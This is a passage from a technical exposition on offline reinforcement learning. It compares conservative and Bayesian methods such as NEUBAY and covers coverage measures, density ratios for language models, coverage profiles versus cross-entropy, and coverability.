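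*Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (October 2026) extends the older algorithms TD3+BC, ReBRAC and IQL, and uses layer normalization to control instability in Q-learning on several difficult OGBench tasks.

### The case against heavy conservatism

MOPO and MOBILE, the two methods in the OGBench table that penalize model uncertainty, did worst. Chung and her coauthors suggest that such penalties can prevent value learning when rewards are rare. Ni and colleagues make a broader case against conservatism. NEUBAY, their method with long simulated rollouts, maximizes the average return over all environments that are plausible given the log, not the return in the worst one:

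max_π E_{m∼posterior}[J_m(π)]

The posterior gives each possible environment m a probability given the log. NEUBAY approximates it with 100 networks. Each simulated episode uses one network throughout, and the policy's input includes the episode so far, so the policy can learn to identify which environment it is in.

This approach comes with a weaker notion of coverage. For each model m, let e_m^π be its mean squared error over the state-action pairs that π visits in that model, and e_m^D its mean squared error over the log. A worst-case analysis uses the largest ratio over all plausible models, whereas the Bayesian coefficient averages first:

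C_Bayes(π) = E_m[e_m^π]/E_m[e_m^D]

Suppose one model has an error of 0.04 under the policy and 0.01 on the log, a ratio of 4. Another fits the log perfectly but has an error of 1 under the policy, so its ratio is infinite. If their posterior probabilities are 90 and 10 percent, the Bayesian coefficient is (0.036 + 0.1)/0.009, or about 15. Swapping the probabilities raises it to about 900. The coefficient is finite only because the first model makes errors on the log, which contains no information about the second model's mistake.

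The guarantee also has a drawback that pessimism avoids, because it depends on the larger of two Bayesian coefficients, one for the optimal policy and one for the learned policy. Ni and coauthors prove that the Bayesian policy can beat the worst-case policy, using a constructed example with two options and a log that has little data on one of them. How often real logs resemble this example is an empirical question.

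| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL robot locomotion, 12 logs | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL robot locomotion, 9 logs | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robotic hand, 6 logs | 21.1 | 28.1 (model-based methods only) |
| D4RL ant mazes, 6 logs | 28.8 | 64.9 (model-based methods only) |

NEUBAY was behind on all four averages, but its results depended strongly on the type of log. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality logs and 5 of 7 medium-quality logs with moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 medium-quality logs with narrow coverage.

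Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY isolates the effect of conservatism. On D4RL locomotion, the average score was 80.1 with no penalty, 80.4 with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 57.4 with a weight of 5. A penalty nearly doubled the score on one Hopper log, from 54.2 to 105.8, but every weight tested greatly reduced the average on the ant mazes. These results are evidence against heavy or uniform penalties, but not against all conservatism.

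NEUBAY's locomotion scores depended far more on long rollouts than on adaptation during an episode. Without memory, its average fell to 75.8 on D4RL and rose to 66.8 on NeoRL. Stopping rollouts when the networks' disagreement passed its 90th percentile in the log, instead of its maximum, cut the D4RL average to 22.5. Like Lu and colleagues, Ni and coauthors tuned their method on scores from the real simulator, with two settings per log.

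### Can coverage be measured from a log?

C_π, which measures coverage, is usually unknown outside one-step problems, so analysts often can't use it to decide how cautious to be with a log. The guarantees for pessimism use the coefficient of a good comparator policy, and nobody has identified that policy yet. Steier recommends estimating substitutes, such as density ratios and feature-based scores, before deployment. If they indicate poor coverage, the developer should hold the policy back and collect more data.

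*Effective sample size* is the simplest substitute. For records with density ratios w₁, …, w_n, it is

(Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i²

For a large log, the effective sample size is about n divided by the average density ratio under the new policy. It can be misleading when the log lacks an important action. Suppose the behavior policy takes action A 99.9 percent of the time and action B otherwise, while the new policy takes each half the time. The average density ratio is about 250, but a log of 100 records has about a 90 percent chance of containing no B. In that case every weight is about 0.5, and the effective sample size is 100, the best possible value. The average weight of 0.5 is still a warning sign, because it should be about 1.

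With several steps, the analyst has to estimate the ratio of occupancies. The true ratio w satisfies the following equation for every function f:

E_{d^D}[w(s, a)(f(s, a) − γf(s′, π))] = (1 − γ)E[f(s₀, π)]

where s₀ is a starting state. An analyst can search for a w that satisfies it for many choices of f. If the policy leaves the log entirely, no w satisfies the equation for all f, but a limited set of test functions may fail to expose this.

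Feature-based scores, such as the *ridge leverage score*, use φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, the quantity under the square root in the penalty for linear MDPs. They share that penalty's weakness, because the score for the clinic's 8 mg dose shrinks as the log grows, even if the reward is not linear in the dose.

An analyst can at least apply such tests to the learned policy, because that policy is known. Poor coverage makes its predicted return unreliable, but a log can cover the learned policy well and still lack data on a better one. For example, if a clinic has always used the same ineffective drug, its records cover a policy of prescribing that drug but contain no data on alternatives that might work better.

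### Density ratios of sampled responses

For a language model, the density ratio of any sampled response is easy to compute, because the new policy and the policy that generated the data both assign a probability to each token. The logarithm of the ratio is the sum of the per-token differences in log probability. Averaging the ratio over many responses sampled from the new policy estimates that policy's average density ratio.

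This estimate can miss rare responses with very large ratios. In the earlier example of a response whose probability rises from one in a million to 1 percent, the average density ratio is about 101. A sample of 50 responses has a 60 percent chance of missing that response, in which case the estimate is about 1. With 300 responses, the chance of missing it is 5 percent.

Even an exact ratio does not show whether the reward model is wrong. If each token of a 200-token response has a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so no log will contain it even if its ratio is 1. The reward model has to generalize from similar responses, and the ratio does not measure similarity. The ratio also compares the new policy with the reference policy, which may not have written the rated responses. It does not show how often either policy writes an excellent response that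 neither has produced so far.

### Why cross-entropy is a poor guide to coverage

Whether a model writes good responses often enough for later training to find them depends partly on pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token of existing text. Developers usually measure progress by cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gives to that text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a different measure, the *coverage profile* of a model π̂:

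Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = Pr_{y∼π}[π(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N]

Here π is the distribution of responses that the model should cover. The profile is the share of those responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of their probability under π. For tasks with right and wrong answers, best-of-N sampling provably succeeds if the profile is small and can fail if it isn't.

Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence KL(π ‖ π̂) plus a constant that does not depend on the model. It therefore averages the logarithm of the ratio, while the coverage profile measures how often the ratio is very large. Suppose every response from π is correct, and consider two models:

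| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct response | 2% on every prompt | 2 × 10⁻⁹ on a tenth of prompts, 100% on the rest |
| KL divergence | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Cov_500 | 0 | 10% |
| Prompts with no correct response in 500 tries | 0.004% | 10% |

Model B has the lower cross-entropy, but making many attempts improves results only for Model A. The KL divergence gives an upper limit on the profile, KL/log(N/e), but this limit is often loose. For N = 500, the limit for Model A is 75 percent.

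Rare responses can widen the gap between the two measures even further. Suppose π gives a response with probability 0.001, and a training set of 500 examples doesn't include it. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives this response a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model fails to cover only 0.1 percent of responses. The divergence also tends to grow with text length, because errors at individual tokens add up.

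Chen, Huang and coauthors trained models on a graph reasoning task to compare KL divergence with coverage. KL divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also better predicted success with many attempts. In another test with increasingly long sequences, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to length, while coverage did not change.

Training on next-token prediction provably tends to improve coverage, and coverage can improve with much less data than it takes to reduce the KL divergence. This result assumes that the model class contains the data distribution. The benefit for a later task also depends on whether the training data include good responses to that task.

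Developers usually cannot compute the profile because they don't know the probabilities under the data distribution. They can when a model is trained to copy another model whose probabilities are available. Chen, Huang and coauthors also propose choosing between saved versions of a model by running tournaments, which use quantities that developers can estimate. In the graph task, the tournaments selected versions that did better over repeated attempts than those with the lowest KL divergence.

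### Labels on the policy's own outputs

New labels can correct mistakes that a fixed dataset leaves hidden. In the earlier best-of-N example, the overrated worthless responses made up only 0.1 percent of the reference policy's output, but best-of-1,000 returned one 63 percent of the time. If five of the responses returned to users by best-of-1,000 are labeled, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one is worthless, compared with 0.5 percent for five responses sampled directly from the reference policy.

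Suppose retraining fixes these mistakes, but the reward model also overrates another group of worthless responses, which makes up 1 in 100,000. Best-of-1,000 returns one of these about 1 percent of the time. Developers now need about 300 labels to have a 95 percent chance of finding one, and fixing the problem raises the average reward by only about 0.01. At a fixed N, each round of retraining takes more labels and raises the reward less. But if the policy keeps moving away from the reference, rarer mistakes become common in its output, so developers have to keep labeling its new responses.

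New data can be added to the old log instead of replacing it. If a fraction λ of the combined data comes from the current policy, that policy's concentrability coefficient is at most 1/λ. If the coefficient was 1,000 for the old log, it is at most 10 with 10 percent new data and at most 2 with 50 percent. The basic error bound depends on the square root of the coefficient, so the first 10 percent reduces the bound by a factor of ten, and the next 40 percent reduces it by a further factor of about 2.2. This agrees with the tandem experiments, where a small share of the passive agent's own data substantially reduced the performance gap. The old log also remains useful for the comparator, whose coefficient at most doubles in an even mixture.

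For language models, Huang, Li and colleagues analyze data from a series of improving policies under a KL-regularized objective. An offline method trained on T rounds of this data has a loss of at most order

e^(2R)(1 + κL/β)/√T

where R is the largest reward, β the penalty weight, L the average regularized loss of the policies that produced the data, and κ the constant in their coverage bound. At R = β = 1, the factor in parentheses falls from about 5.7 to 1.5 as L falls from 0.5 to 0.05. It cannot fall below 1, so once the policies are nearly optimal, further rounds reduce noise but hardly improve coverage.

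Developers can also make future logs more useful by adding a little randomness to a working system, which Jiang and Xie note is common in one-step applications. If a system with ten possible actions chooses at random 1 percent of the time, each action has a probability of at least 0.001, so no policy's density ratio can exceed 1,000.

### Coverability

How much new data can help depends on the environment. A 2023 paper by Xie and others measures this with *coverability*, the smallest coefficient that any data distribution could achieve for all policies at once. Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023), in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage conditions?*, give the definition for episodes of H steps:

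C_cov = min_μ max_{π,h,s,a} d_h^π(s, a)/μ_h(s, a) = max_h Σ_{s,a} max_π d_h^π(s, a)

where d_h^π is the distribution of state-action pairs at step h, and μ is the data distribution. The second expression adds up the highest frequency with which any policy can reach each pair. To see why the two are equal, suppose no ratio exceeds C. Then each of these highest frequencies is at most Cμ_h(s, a), so their sum is at most C. A μ_h proportional to the highest frequencies achieves this limit.

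In the three-state corridor with two actions, coverability is only 3, because at any step a policy can go forward, stop or have stopped already. The always-forward policy's coefficient of 1,000 was due to the logged data, not the environment. In the tree with four actions and ten steps, coverability is about a million.

Xie and his coauthors proved that an online learner can do well when coverability is small and the function class satisfies realizability and Bellman completeness, even if the learner has no logged data and does not know the best data distribution. When the learner tries a policy that reaches poorly covered state-action pairs, it also collects data there. Low coverability limits how often this can happen, because a modest number of well-chosen episodes can cover every policy.

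Liu, Viano and Cevher describe a hybrid method by Song and others that uses offline data to make online learning computationally efficient. Many online methods with similar guarantees lack this efficiency. They also cite a result that, in some tabular problems, offline data do not reduce the number of online episodes needed.

For a language model with a KL penalty, the best regularized policy has a density ratio of at most exp(R/β). Restricting the search to policies within this limit keeps coverability at or below exp(R/β) too. This limit is very large when the penalty is weak, so labeling only the current policy's responses may miss the best ones for a long time. The online method that Huang, Li and coauthors build on deliberately explores instead, and the bound on its total loss over T rounds grows with the square root of the product of coverability and T.
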